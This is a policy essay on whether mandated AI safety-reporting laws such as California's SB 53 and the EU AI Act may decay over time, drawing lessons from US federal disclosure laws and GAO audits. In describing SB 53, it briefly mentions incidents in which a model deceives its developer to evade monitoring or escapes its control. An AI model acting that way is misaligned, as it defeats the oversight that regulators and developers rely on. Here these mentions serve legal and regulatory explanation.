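# Why mandated AI transparency reporting may decay: evidence from US federal disclosure laws

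## What the federal disclosure laws and the AI reporting laws require

Several governments now require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish safety documents and report serious incidents to the authorities. These laws are too new for their own record to show whether the reports will still be complete and accurate in ten years, or whether anyone will still use them. California's main law took effect in January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

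US federal law offers a much longer record. Since 1993 Congress has passed a series of disclosure laws, which require an organisation to publish specified information about itself or give it to the government, and auditors have repeatedly checked how well agencies complied. They found that some reporting improved while they were monitoring it, some stayed incomplete, and some lost the checks that had kept it accurate.

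### Four federal laws

Congress passed the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 in response to a complaint that it could see what agencies spent but not what they achieved. Each agency must write a multi-year strategic plan, an annual plan with measurable goals, and an annual report to the President and Congress that compares results with those goals. Under a 2010 revision, large agencies also choose a few priority goals, and their senior officials review progress every quarter. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues agencies' reporting guidance, runs a public website for the results and must keep an inventory of federal programmes. Checking is fairly light. Agencies describe how they make sure their own data are reliable, OMB judges each year whether they met their goals, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies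 for Congress, reviews how the law is working. Inspectors general, whose offices audit and investigate agencies from within, have no standing duty under the act to test the figures.

The Federal Funding Accountability and Transparency Act of 2006 required OMB to set up a free public website of federal awards, such as contracts, grants and loans. According to *Federal Information Transparency* (Arkin, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to a Senate committee, the site, now USAspending.gov, opened in December 2007 and at first showed only obligations, the sums the government had committed itself to pay. Agencies report their own awards. Organisations that pass on part of a federal grant must report each of these "subawards" above $30,000, although the smallest recipients are exempt. The agency that made the grant must make sure they do.

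The Digital Accountability and Transparency Act of 2014, or DATA Act, expanded the data agencies send to the same site. They now report the money Congress appropriated and the money they paid out as well as the sums they committed, link awards to programmes, and disclose spending on themselves, such as total staff pay. As an independent check, the act also required each agency's inspector general to periodically sample the agency's data and report whether it was complete, timely and accurate. That requirement expired in 2021, and GAO has suggested that Congress consider extending it. The Stop Secret Spending Act, which would require such reviews for ten more years, was still waiting on the Senate calendar when Arkin testified in March 2026.

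The OPEN Government Data Act, which Congress passed in December 2018 as part of a larger statute on evidence in policymaking, covers government data in general. Agencies must publish their data in open formats that computers can read, unless they have grounds to withhold them. They must also keep an inventory of their data sets, which feeds a central public catalogue, Data.gov. Each agency has a chief data officer responsible for this work. OMB writes the guidance and must report every two years on how well agencies comply. The act does not require anything like the sampling that inspectors general once had to do under the DATA Act.

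### What the federal overseers can and cannot do

GAO can demand an agency's records, audit almost any federal programme and publish what it finds, but it cannot order anyone to make changes. It makes recommendations to agencies, suggests legislation to Congress, and publicly tracks who has acted on them. Arkin showed with cases from the spending data that the results vary a good deal. In 2023 GAO found OMB's guidance unclear on how agencies should maintain the quality of subaward data, and in 2024 OMB issued clearer guidance. OMB also accepted GAO's recommendation to issue guidance that would make agencies' emergency spending figures consistent across public sources, but by January 2026 it had given GAO no further information about progress. Congress can be just as slow. In April 2022 GAO suggested a change in the law so that the Department of Health and Human Services could collect the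 data it needs to estimate improper payments in the main cash welfare programme, but Congress had not made the change nearly four years later.

OMB has more leverage, because it reviews every agency's budget request. Its guidance sets the definitions, forms and deadlines for carrying out a statute, so omissions in the guidance soon lead to missing data. The 2006 act does not mention "other transaction agreements", a flexible kind of deal that falls outside some of the usual procurement rules. OMB told GAO that it had issued no guidance specific to them and advised agencies to report them according to the type of funding they most resembled. The Treasury Department, which works with OMB on the spending data, thought agencies should not report them to USAspending.gov at all. GAO later identified $77.5 billion of these agreements that the Defense Department had entered in a procurement database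 over five years but that never reached the site. OMB is also in an awkward position as an overseer, because it must publish some of the required reports itself, including the programme inventory.

An inspector general reports both to the head of the agency and to Congress. Inspectors general can open their own audits, read the agency's files, subpoena documents from outside the government and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors. Like GAO, they can only recommend that the agency correct a bad report. Their staff also have many competing demands, so a statutory duty to review a particular set of data matters. After a 2019 law set requirements for how agencies estimate and report improper payments, inspectors general continued their required reviews of compliance. The Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency's review procedures for fiscal year 2023 could not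 produce reliable estimates, and reached a similar finding for some programmes a year later. Inspectors general have had no comparable statutory duty to review the spending data since 2021.

### What the AI laws require

The AI laws apply to a much smaller group. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have used, or have set out to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a single model. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenues above $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). In the statute, whose text is in *California SB 53* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, legislators found that the main developers were already publishing safety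 frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave the public consistent or sufficient information. The law was meant to make reporting "mandatory, standardized, and objective".

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document stating how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must be of a certain kind, such as a model giving expert-level help in making a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Developers write their own frameworks, so their obligations depend heavily on what they commit to.

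When a frontier developer releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must also publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can include this information in a longer document, such as the system card that many already publish with a model.

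A developer must also report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Training data fall under a separate California law, AB 2013. The law (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024) required developers to post a description of the data behind their generative AI systems by 1 January 2026, and requires a new one before each later release. The description must cover where the data came from, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. The law has no size threshold, so it reaches far beyond the frontier companies. It covers systems released to Californians since the start of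 2022, with a few exceptions such as those for national defence. It contains no penalty of its own and assigns no agency to enforce it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. Pao, Brien and Quinn, three partners at the law firm Cooley, reported in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) that a federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend it during the case, and that xAI was appealing.

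New York and Illinois have followed California closely. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). Much of the wording in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches SB 53 nearly line for line, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its substantive duties start only in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Its main addition is an outside audit, which the bill the legislature passed before signature required every year (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures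 Act*).

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider of such a model must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says providers must use the form published with the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. Companies with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models pose. Article 55, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires them to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". According to the Commission, most of the companies concerned have signed a code of practice that explains these duties in detail. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August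 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Pao and colleagues point out that New York makes the framework and the transparency report public, while incident reports and regular summaries of risks from a company's internal use of its models go to the state in confidence. California divides them in the same way. Starting in 2027, it will publish information about incidents, but only in anonymous, combined form. Outsiders can check whether a framework exists and whether it has changed, but only the state could find out whether a company reported every incident, and the state may know only what the company told it.

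### What counts as decay

Decay is a fall over time in how fully or accurately organisations make a required report, in how much anyone uses it, or in enforcement of the duty. This excludes rules that never worked, and it also excludes OMB's programme inventory, which is very late but improving. GAO found in March 2026 that the inventory still left out whole categories, including defence and foreign assistance, more than fifteen years after Congress asked for it. But OMB had expanded it to more than 2,600 programmes in January 2025.

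Decay can take five forms.

- Reports go missing. GAO estimated that about 70 percent of one group of small-business research awards involved a subcontractor or consultant, yet only 10 percent of the awards it reviewed had any subaward information on USAspending.gov.
- Reports are wrong. One subaward on the same site had a value of $1 quintillion, many times the size of the world economy.
- Reports go unused. An agency publishes its results every year, and its managers never look at them when they decide where to move staff or money.
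- Reporters game the figures, improving the number without improving the thing it is meant to measure. In 2014 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs found about 1,700 veterans in Phoenix who were waiting for care but were not on the official waiting list, which made reported waits look shorter.
- Nobody enforces the duty. GAO found in 2023 that 49 of 152 federal agencies sent no data to USAspending.gov, and that neither the Treasury nor OMB had clear responsibility for deciding which of them had to.

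Most of these examples come from a single point in time, so they cannot show a decline. The missing subawards may have been missing from the start, and many of the 49 agencies that did not report may have been exempt all along. Finding decay requires applying the same test and counting the same things at two dates. Among the cases above, the clearest change over time is the lapse of the inspectors general's reviews in 2021, which was a change in the checking rather than in the reports. Such a lapse is easy to miss because errors stop turning up when a check stops, whether or not the data have improved.

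The same failures could occur under the AI reporting laws. A developer could release a model without a transparency report, or publish one that misdescribes its tests. It could also rewrite its framework so loosely that it could hardly violate it, which would be a fairly clear case of gaming. Officials could leave incident reports unread, and an attorney general could decide that a lawsuit was not worth the cost.

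### Agencies and companies

The two sets of laws differ mainly in who has to report. Most of the federal laws apply to government agencies, while the AI laws apply to companies.

Companies face penalties that agencies do not. An agency that files a bad report risks an unpleasant hearing and perhaps a harder time over its budget. California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Each penalty would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and far less for the biggest ones. The European fines could be much larger. But SB 53 gives no auditor the routine access to a developer's files that GAO and the inspectors general have to an agency's. The Illinois audits and the European Commission's powers to demand documents and evaluate models itself come closer.

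Companies also have more to lose by being frank. A detailed report can help a competitor or a plaintiff. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets if they explain the redaction. Pao and colleagues warn that every transparency report and incident report adds to a record that courts can compare with what a company tells investors. They consider this a growing danger, citing 16 securities class actions over AI in 2025, up from 7 in 2023. The risk of lawsuits should make companies careful not to publish falsehoods, but it may also make them vague. The lawyers themselves advise keeping public statements in plain, non-technical language that is harder to measure against a legal definition. If developers write their frameworks this way, the documents could stay accurate for years while becoming less useful.

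Some federal disclosure rules, like the AI laws, apply to private bodies. Hospitals, for example, must publish their prices, and such duties are a closer match for the AI laws than anything an agency reports about itself. Even under the spending laws, subaward data come from the organisations that receive the grants, including universities, charities and state governments. The quintillion-dollar entry was in those data and reached the public website. The agency that made the grant shared the fault, because it was responsible for making sure its recipients reported properly, though GAO found the guidance it worked under unclear.

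## Why disclosure rules weaken or strengthen over time

Disclosure laws place most of their burden on the organisations that must report. These organisations pay staff to gather the data, and the data may embarrass them or help a competitor. The benefits are spread across many more people, few of whom gain enough to put effort into defending the law. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in 1980 that industries can often turn such rules to their own advantage, because they have a much stronger reason to organise than the people who benefit.

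In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2002) built on Wilson's argument, adding that Congress tends to pass disclosure laws just after a scandal, when public anger briefly outweighs lobbying. The cost of reporting remains after the anger fades. By this reasoning most disclosure laws should become mere paperwork, and the researchers wanted to know why some had instead improved for decades.

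### Who gains from better reports

They argued that a disclosure law lasts if somebody with influence gains from improving it. Sometimes the users organise, a politician takes up their cause, or a few of the reporting companies decide that fuller disclosure would suit them. Food manufacturers came to support national nutrition labels partly to avoid differing state rules and partly because labels helped them sell healthier products. Coca-Cola announced in 2002 that it would count executives' stock options as an expense, which lowered its reported profits but reassured investors. It then had a reason to want other companies to do the same.

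Fung and colleagues judged whether disclosure rules had improved by their scope, accuracy and use. Scope means how much of the problem the reports cover, so it can shrink even if nobody amends the law. California's SB 53, for example, has a fixed computing threshold. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, some of those models will fall outside the law.

*What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, a chapter of the same researchers' 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, compares fifteen American disclosure systems. Reporting on company finances, mortgage lending and school performance had improved in all three respects. Reporting on toxic pollution, nutrition and campaign donations had improved in some, and reporting on union finances and workplace hazards had barely improved. These results broadly fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it because the researchers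 themselves judged both how strong the users were and how much each system had improved. School report cards fit less well, since they improved in all three respects even though the researchers describe parents as scattered and fairly unorganised.

Mortgage disclosure rules grew stronger after community groups gained a use for the data. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 passed the Senate by 47 votes to 45, over the banks' objections. At first lenders reported only the number and value of their loans in each neighbourhood, and anyone who wanted the figures had to ask at the lender's office. In 1977 Congress required lenders to meet the credit needs of the areas where they did business, and told regulators to consider their records when deciding on mergers. Community groups could then use the loan figures to oppose mergers, which gave them a reason to study the figures and ask for better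 ones. In 1989 Congress made lenders report applicants' race, sex and income as well. Banks committed $8.8 billion to lending, investment and services under the 1977 law in its first fourteen years, and more than $1.09 trillion from 1992 to 2000. Regulators were also reviewing a wave of mergers by then, so the better data probably explain only part of the increase.

Few union members requested their unions' financial reports. In 1959, after Senate hearings exposed corruption, Congress required unions to report their finances. For four decades, a member who wanted to see a report had to visit a Labor Department office or write in and pay by the page, and large reports typically ran to well over a hundred pages. Few unions had an internal opposition that could read the reports for other members. In 1997 the department answered about 8,000 requests, when the law covered 13 million members. GAO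 estimated in 2000 that a quarter of unions were delinquent in filing.

The union reports were weak from the beginning, so they do not count as decay. Most of the failures Fung and colleagues describe also began as weak laws, and their theory is better at explaining why a law stays weak than why a good one gets worse. Nutrition labels come closer to decay. The share of shoppers who said a label had made them stop buying a product fell from about a third in 1995 and 1996 to 28 percent in 1997. Congress also exempted dietary supplements from the usual disclosure rules in 1994, when supplement sales were rising quickly.

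### How securities reporting grew

The reports that American companies file for investors have the longest record of growth. By 1932 shares on the New York Stock Exchange had lost 83 percent of their value, and congressional hearings had uncovered inflated earnings and insider trading. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 made publicly traded companies file standard quarterly and annual reports. Business groups won large exemptions, including ones for railroad shares, securities sold within a single state and all stock already on the market. Companies kept wide discretion over how to present their figures. Felix Frankfurter, who advised President Franklin Roosevelt on the legislation, called the 1933 act a "modest first installment".

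The second round of reform came slowly. In 1934 Congress gave the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power to set uniform accounting standards, but for about forty years the commission largely left the job to accountants. Until 1963 companies did not even have to disclose which accounting methods they used. This freedom became a serious problem in the 1960s, when companies making acquisitions could report an instant jump in earnings by choosing methods that hid part of a merger's cost. Mergers absorbed 22 percent of the Fortune 500 between 1962 and 1969. After conglomerates' share prices collapsed, Congress required bidders for large stakes to disclose their offers, and the SEC made companies report results by product line. After the Dow Jones average fell 35 percent in 1969 and 1970, the accounting profession replaced its weak standards board with the Financial Accounting Standards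 Board, which had more staff and broader funding.

Later reforms also followed scandals. Revelations of corporate bribery led to new rules in 1977. The energy trader Enron had a market value of $77 billion in October 2001 and was bankrupt about two months later. Congress responded with government oversight of accounting and limits on the consulting that auditors could sell to their clients.

Scandals explain when the rules changed, but people who worked with the reports every day also pushed for change. Pension funds had money at stake and staff who could read the accounts. Analysts needed reliable figures, stock exchanges needed investors' confidence, and accountants had reputations to protect. Graham noted in *Disclosure Dilemmas* that accountants later led the push for international standards, which 168 countries have now adopted. In the same essay, written after leading AI companies made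 voluntary transparency commitments in July 2023, she warned AI regulators that disclosure laws can take years or decades to make products safer.

Accountants did not always push for better reporting. In the 1990s the five biggest firms earned large fees by helping companies get around the reporting rules, and Enron's own auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed soon after its client. Professionals who handle the reports improve them only as long as their income depends on accuracy. Enron also shows that rules can improve faster than reports. The requirements were far stricter in 2001 than in 1934, but Enron could still hide huge losses in partnerships kept off its balance sheet.

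### Pressure on the figures

Fung and colleagues expect reports to improve as more people rely on them, but Goodhart's law and Campbell's law suggest that heavy use can also make figures worse. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in work on monetary policy, that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. People usually shorten this to the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social programmes in the same decade. He argued that the more officials base decisions on a number, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it describes.

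A reported figure can improve when the performance it is meant to measure has not, even if nobody lies. For example, an AI developer might publish the share of dangerous requests that its model refuses on a standard test. If it then trains the model on very similar questions, it can truthfully report a higher score for a model that is no safer in ordinary use. People can also falsify the figure, as staff at the Phoenix veterans' hospital did with waiting lists.

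Campus crime statistics can mislead even when nobody manipulates them. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) discusses the Clery Act, which requires about 6,600 American colleges to publish the number of crimes on campus. A college that polices its campus well and encourages students to report crimes will record more crimes, and so look more dangerous, than a college that does neither. Some experts also suspected that colleges were manipulating the numbers.

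The more people rely on a report, the more they demand accuracy, and the more the reporting organization gains by distorting it. Which effect is stronger should depend on whether anyone can check the figures. Investors have auditors, however imperfect, while a student choosing a college cannot verify its crime statistics.

A law can also disappoint its sponsors when the organisations it regulates decide what counts as compliance. In a 1992 article, summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman noted that the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, which left employers to decide how to comply. Many wrote policies and set up offices to handle complaints. By 2016, when Edelman published *Working Law*, virtually every company had an antidiscrimination policy, yet women and minorities were still underrepresented,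 especially in senior jobs. She argued that judges had come to accept the policies themselves as evidence of compliance. Scholars call this symbolic compliance. Her evidence does not prove that the policies achieved nothing, since discrimination might have been worse without them.

Symbolic compliance is hard to detect because every required document exists and may be accurate, so an auditor who only counted documents would miss it. The AI laws may be especially vulnerable to it because developers write their own frameworks.

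### The case that mandated disclosure fails

Ben-Shahar and Schneider, law professors at Chicago and Michigan, think mandated disclosure is a mistake. They argue that it works only if a long series of unlikely things all happen. Lawmakers must choose the right information and describe it clearly. The organisation must interpret the rule, collect the data and present them well, though it often has reasons not to. Readers must then find the report, understand it and use it to make a better decision. When something goes wrong, lawmakers usually add another requirement and almost never remove one.

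Ben-Shahar and Schneider's most original point is that disclosures compete with one another for people's attention. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar 2014), a short summary of their book, gives the example of a new mortgage form that a federal bureau had carefully designed. The form did well in laboratory tests, but real borrowers received it among at least fifty forms. Ben-Shahar compares people's attention to common land that each new law grazes a little more heavily. He also argues that reliable experts who digest information for the public mostly replace mandatory disclosure and do not need it for their work.

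This last claim contradicts Fung and colleagues, and the history of mortgage disclosure is evidence against it. In 1988 two journalists in Atlanta documented how banks were neglecting parts of the city, and community groups elsewhere used lenders' mandatory reports to negotiate with them. Banks had opposed the reporting law from the start, so neither the journalists nor the community groups could have counted on them to release the figures voluntarily.

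Other scholars have replied that the two professors generalise too far. Eric Orts, of the Wharton business school, wrote in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that securities reports probably reduce fraud, and he also cited tax returns and the Energy Star label for efficient appliances. Energy Star is a poor example, because manufacturers choose whether to take part. Tax returns are a better one, because trained officials read them and can act on what they find. State officials who receive AI incident reports may be able to do the same.

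Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, accepted much of the criticism but rejected a general presumption against disclosure, and called for careful tests of which disclosures work. He cited a study of Starbucks, where average calories per purchase fell 6 percent after the chain had to post calorie counts. Customers' knowledge of how many calories the items contained did not measurably improve, but they mentioned calories and health more often as reasons for their choices, so the notices may have worked mainly as a reminder.

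The case against mandated disclosure is strongest where ordinary people face unfamiliar choices, such as a mortgage or an operation. AI safety reports mostly have expert readers, such as researchers, regulators and competitors, so the argument that disclosure confuses consumers matters less. The argument that organisations are unwilling to report still applies in full. Ben-Shahar and Schneider observed that many organisations can obey the letter of a rule and ignore its spirit at little legal risk, because most omissions do not hurt anyone badly enough to provoke a lawsuit.

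### What an omission costs

Fung and colleagues insist that disclosure laws need enforcement like any other, since organisations weigh the cost of reporting against the expected cost of failing to report. An organisation that cared only about money would leave a section out of its report if:

*cost of reporting > (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty) + expected reputational loss*

Reporting takes staff time and can harm the company when competitors or plaintiffs read the section. The expected reputational loss from an omission is the probability that it becomes known multiplied by the damage if it does.

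With SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million and a 10 percent chance that the state acts, the expected penalty is $100,000. If a required section would cost $500,000 to prepare and nobody else would notice its absence, the company would save $400,000 on average by omitting it. The chance of a penalty would have to be 50 percent for the company to break even. If the section cost $2 million, even a certain penalty for a single violation would be too small to change the decision.

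These sums are tiny for a frontier developer. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is about $128,000 a minute, so the maximum penalty equals roughly eight minutes of revenue, and the expected penalty less than one. The European Union's maximum fine, 3 percent of annual turnover, would be about $2 billion at that quarter's pace, and a 10 percent chance of paying it would make the expected penalty about $200 million.

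Reputational losses can make full reporting worthwhile even under California's penalties. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the omission becomes public and costs the company $17 million in lost business, a tenth of one percent of that quarter's revenue. The expected loss is $1.7 million, seventeen times the expected fine and more than enough to justify a $500,000 section. Public contracts could have a larger effect. If a government made full reporting a condition of contracts that brought the company $100 million in profit, a 5 percent risk of losing them would be an expected loss of $5 million. These figures are only illustrations, but they suggest that customers and the press may matter more than the fine, provided someone notices the omission. If people stop reading the reports, the expected reputational loss falls towards zero, leaving only the $100,000 expected fine.

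The chance of a penalty also depends on the type of failure. Anyone can see that a report is missing, but only an inspector with access to internal files may be able to discover that a published one is false. Companies that must report their toxic releases face high penalties for failing to disclose, but no one systematically audits their figures, which they are allowed to estimate by methods they choose. Unions were unlikely to be inspected and faced modest penalties, which fits their poor filing record.

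Real organisations are less calculating than the formula assumes. Many comply because their lawyers insist or their staff would object to breaking the law. If the formula held strictly, federal agencies, which pay no fines, would omit inconvenient information unless Congress, OMB or the press would make them regret it.

### What to look for in the record

If Fung and colleagues are right, reports should become fuller and more accurate where organised users depend on them, with the biggest gains soon after scandals. Reports without such users should stay thin, whatever the statute requires. Based on the penalty calculation, missing reports will probably be less common than vague or inaccurate ones, at least where outsiders can tell that a report is missing, and accuracy will probably slip once auditors stop checking.

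Campbell's law implies that deliberate distortion will cluster in the figures that affect budgets, bonuses or reputations, while figures that nobody uses should contain careless mistakes. If Edelman's account applies to disclosure, counts of filed documents will look much better than any measure of what organisations actually do, especially where organisations define their own duties. If Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right, officials and the public will mostly ignore the reports, and additional requirements will not help. A report that officials used for years to make decisions would be good evidence against the strongest version of their claim.

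The predictions differ most for heavily used reports, which Fung and colleagues would expect to improve and Campbell would expect to get worse. The most informative comparison would be between heavily used reports that independent auditors check and equally important reports that they do not check.

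## Audits that count whether required reports were filed

If organisations weigh the burden of reporting against the risk of exposure, they should rarely skip a report if anyone can see that it is missing. Auditors can test this by listing the duties in a statute, looking for the document or data that would satisfy each one, and recording whether the organisation did all, some or none of what the law requires. They can then calculate a compliance rate, either as the share of duties that one organisation fulfilled or as the share of organisations that fulfilled one duty.

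The method takes little effort and its results are hard to dispute, but they depend heavily on what the auditors accept. For GAO's *Federal Programs* (2026), an audit of OMB's inventory of federal programmes, one analyst compared the inventory website with 20 statutory requirements and a second independently confirmed the comparison. The site has more than 2,600 programme pages, so for many of the requirements the analysts checked one page for each type of programme. A page passed if it had a section giving the required kind of information. The analysts did not check whether the information was accurate or whether the other pages also included it.

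### The programme inventory

Congress first required the inventory in January 2011. OMB first published it in May 2013, as separate lists from 24 large agencies with 1,524 programmes in total. OMB had let each agency decide what counted as a programme, so some based their lists on their budgets and others on their organisation charts. GAO then searched the lists for 158 science and mathematics education programmes it already knew about. It found nine under the same name and another 42 by reading the descriptions, but could not identify the remaining 107. OMB had told agencies to ask Congress and other outside users what they needed. No agency did so, and officials at several thought OMB was doing it for them.

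A replacement took more than ten years. Congress rewrote the requirement in January 2021 and gave OMB until January 2024 to comply, with an optional one-year extension. OMB opened a single website in February 2024. In January 2025 it added tax breaks and interest on the national debt to the grants, loans and other assistance the site already listed. GAO calculates that the site now covers about 61 percent of federal spending.

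GAO judged that the 2025 site met seven of the 20 requirements, partly met seven and did not meet six. OMB did best where agencies had already reported the data somewhere else. The site gives each programme's purpose and the amounts paid out, and it links to USAspending.gov for details of individual awards. It does not show how much Congress appropriated for a programme, what share went on administration, how the programme serves its agency's goals, or whether anyone has evaluated it. Readers also cannot match programmes to the activities listed in the president's budget.

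The last unmet requirement is an archive. When OMB posted the 2025 version, it did not keep the 2024 version on the site, so users can no longer compare the two, as they would need to do to detect decay. GAO found that OMB fully met the requirement to update the inventory every year, but only one update had come due by then, and OMB had made it on time.

In July 2024, OMB staff described to GAO how they planned to use other government data in the inventory. GAO asked OMB in March 2025 whether it had a list of the kinds of programme still missing from the inventory, and asked more questions that November. OMB had not replied by February 2026.

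The slow growth since 2024 reflects lateness rather than decline. The long gap after 2013 looks more like decay, but the lists were so inconsistent that there was little good reporting to lose. OMB's record on the wider performance law is better than its record on the inventory. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2025) counted 114 recommendations GAO had made since the law's 2010 revision. Agencies had carried out 51 of the 53 addressed to them, and OMB had carried out 43 of its 61. Eleven of the 18 that OMB had not finished concerned the inventory.

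### Who has to report

The compliance rate for USAspending.gov is uncertain because nobody has settled which agencies must report to it. GAO compared the site with the 152 agencies in the government's consolidated financial statements for fiscal year 2022 and found that 49, about a third, had sent no data. The true rate of non-compliance could be far lower, because many of the 49 may be exempt.

The gap is also smaller when measured in money. More than 20 of the 49 agencies belonged to the executive branch, and according to Arkin their net outlays that year came to more than $5 billion, while the government as a whole spends trillions.

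GAO could not find $77.5 billion of the Defense Department's "other transaction agreements" on the site for fiscal years 2021 to 2025. That averages $15.5 billion a year, about three times the yearly outlays of the executive agencies that did not report. A count of reporting agencies would have missed this gap, because the Defense Department does report to the site. GAO found it only by checking a second federal database. If the Treasury's reading of the law is correct, the department broke no rule by leaving the agreements out.

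GAO has suggested that Congress name these agreements in the statute and put the Treasury in charge of deciding who must report. Both changes would give future auditors a fixed list to check filed reports against.

This problem would be harder for an auditor of California's training-data law, AB 2013. The law has no size threshold and no designated enforcer, so probably no official will compile a list of the companies that must publish a description. Federal agencies' inventories of their own AI systems pose a similar problem, because readers can't tell from an inventory what the agency left out.

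### Five and a half years without guidance

The OPEN Government Data Act gave OMB until July 2019 to tell agencies how to build their data inventories, and until January 2020 to tell them how to make their data open by default. It also required OMB to issue a compliance report every two years, with the first due in January 2020. When GAO's *Open Data* (2020) came out that October, OMB had issued neither the inventory guidance nor the compliance report, although it had sent a draft of the guidance to agencies' chief data officers in September.

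A year later OMB had still not finished the guidance. Its staff told GAO that the pandemic and the change of president had delayed them. Senator Charles Grassley objected in a letter to OMB that the guidance should have come out before the pandemic began.

Agencies kept filing data inventories in the meantime because a 2013 OMB policy already required them and OMB told agencies to keep following it. In 2020 GAO found that all 24 of the largest agencies displayed an inventory. But GAO's *Open Data* (2021) explained that, without OMB's guidance, it was not practical to assess whether each inventory was complete. The four agencies GAO examined more closely differed a great deal. The Justice Department had 1,514 data sets on the central catalogue, Data.gov, while AmeriCorps, the national service agency, had 1,000 on its own website and none on Data.gov.

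OMB maintained that it was already reporting on compliance through a public dashboard run by the General Services Administration. GAO was not persuaded. At its latest update, for June 2021, the dashboard covered 40 of the 85 agencies that considered themselves subject to the act. It left out several of the act's requirements, such as writing an open data plan, and still contained errors that GAO had flagged a year earlier. The General Services Administration told GAO that it planned to replace the dashboard rather than update it.

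OMB issued the guidance on 15 January 2025, five and a half years after the first deadline and in the last days of the Biden administration. The memo, *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), replaced the 2013 policy and covered both the inventories and the duty to make data open by default. It was still in force two weeks into the new administration, according to *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for members of Congress.

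Some agencies then moved quickly. The National Archives published an open data plan in August 2025, according to its *Open Data* page, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency released its *Open Data Plan* (2025) the same month. Both agencies said they were responding to the new memo, which suggests that the lack of a memo had held agencies back, though two plans are too few to estimate a compliance rate.

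The CRS reviewed the catalogue again in May 2026 (*Data.gov*, 2026). According to a summary on the website Legis1, it found that agencies have broad discretion over what they list, that the catalogue is not reliably accurate, and that OMB still owes Congress the compliance report. By then four due dates for that report had passed.

Most of this is lateness, as with the guidance, which has now been issued. The dashboard comes closer to decay, because OMB relied on it as its compliance report while the agency running it no longer planned to update it. Legis1 also noted that the Trump administration has been removing data sets from public view. That would be a real decline in reporting, but people outside government can't easily measure it without a reliable inventory from before the removals.

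### Reviews that stopped when they became compulsory

The clearest decline is in agencies' strategic reviews. Once a year, senior officials are supposed to judge progress on each goal in their agency's strategic plan and decide what to change. OMB called for these reviews in 2012, and agencies began holding them in 2014. The Federal Agency Performance Act, enacted in December 2024, made the reviews a legal duty and required each agency to summarise the results in its annual performance report.

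GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2026) divided the duty into 15 requirements and examined four agencies that had all held such reviews in the past. None had fully implemented the new law. Only the Department of Homeland Security held a review in 2025, and it had started preparing before the law passed. The other three gave different reasons for skipping theirs:

- The State Department was busy with an internal restructuring, and said that its reviews of contracts and foreign aid had served a similar purpose.
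- The Treasury had consulted about 80 of its leaders on a new strategic plan instead.
- The General Services Administration said that OMB had instructed it in July 2025 not to hold a review. It had no document to prove this, GAO could not verify it with OMB, and the other agencies did not report any such instruction.

GAO also checked the agencies' written procedures. The Treasury's documents covered 13 of the 15 requirements and Homeland Security's covered 12, while the State Department and the General Services Administration had little or nothing in writing for future reviews. An auditor who counted only procedures would have ranked the Treasury first in a year when it did not hold a review. This is a small instance of the symbolic compliance that Edelman described in private companies.

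OMB's guidance covered only 10 of the 15 requirements, and GAO found one passage plainly wrong. In it, OMB tells agencies that in a year when the presidency changes hands, they need not report results for goals the new administration does not share. The 2024 act does not allow this exception, though OMB has made similar ones since 2017. The exception lets agencies leave out the final results for an outgoing administration's goals.

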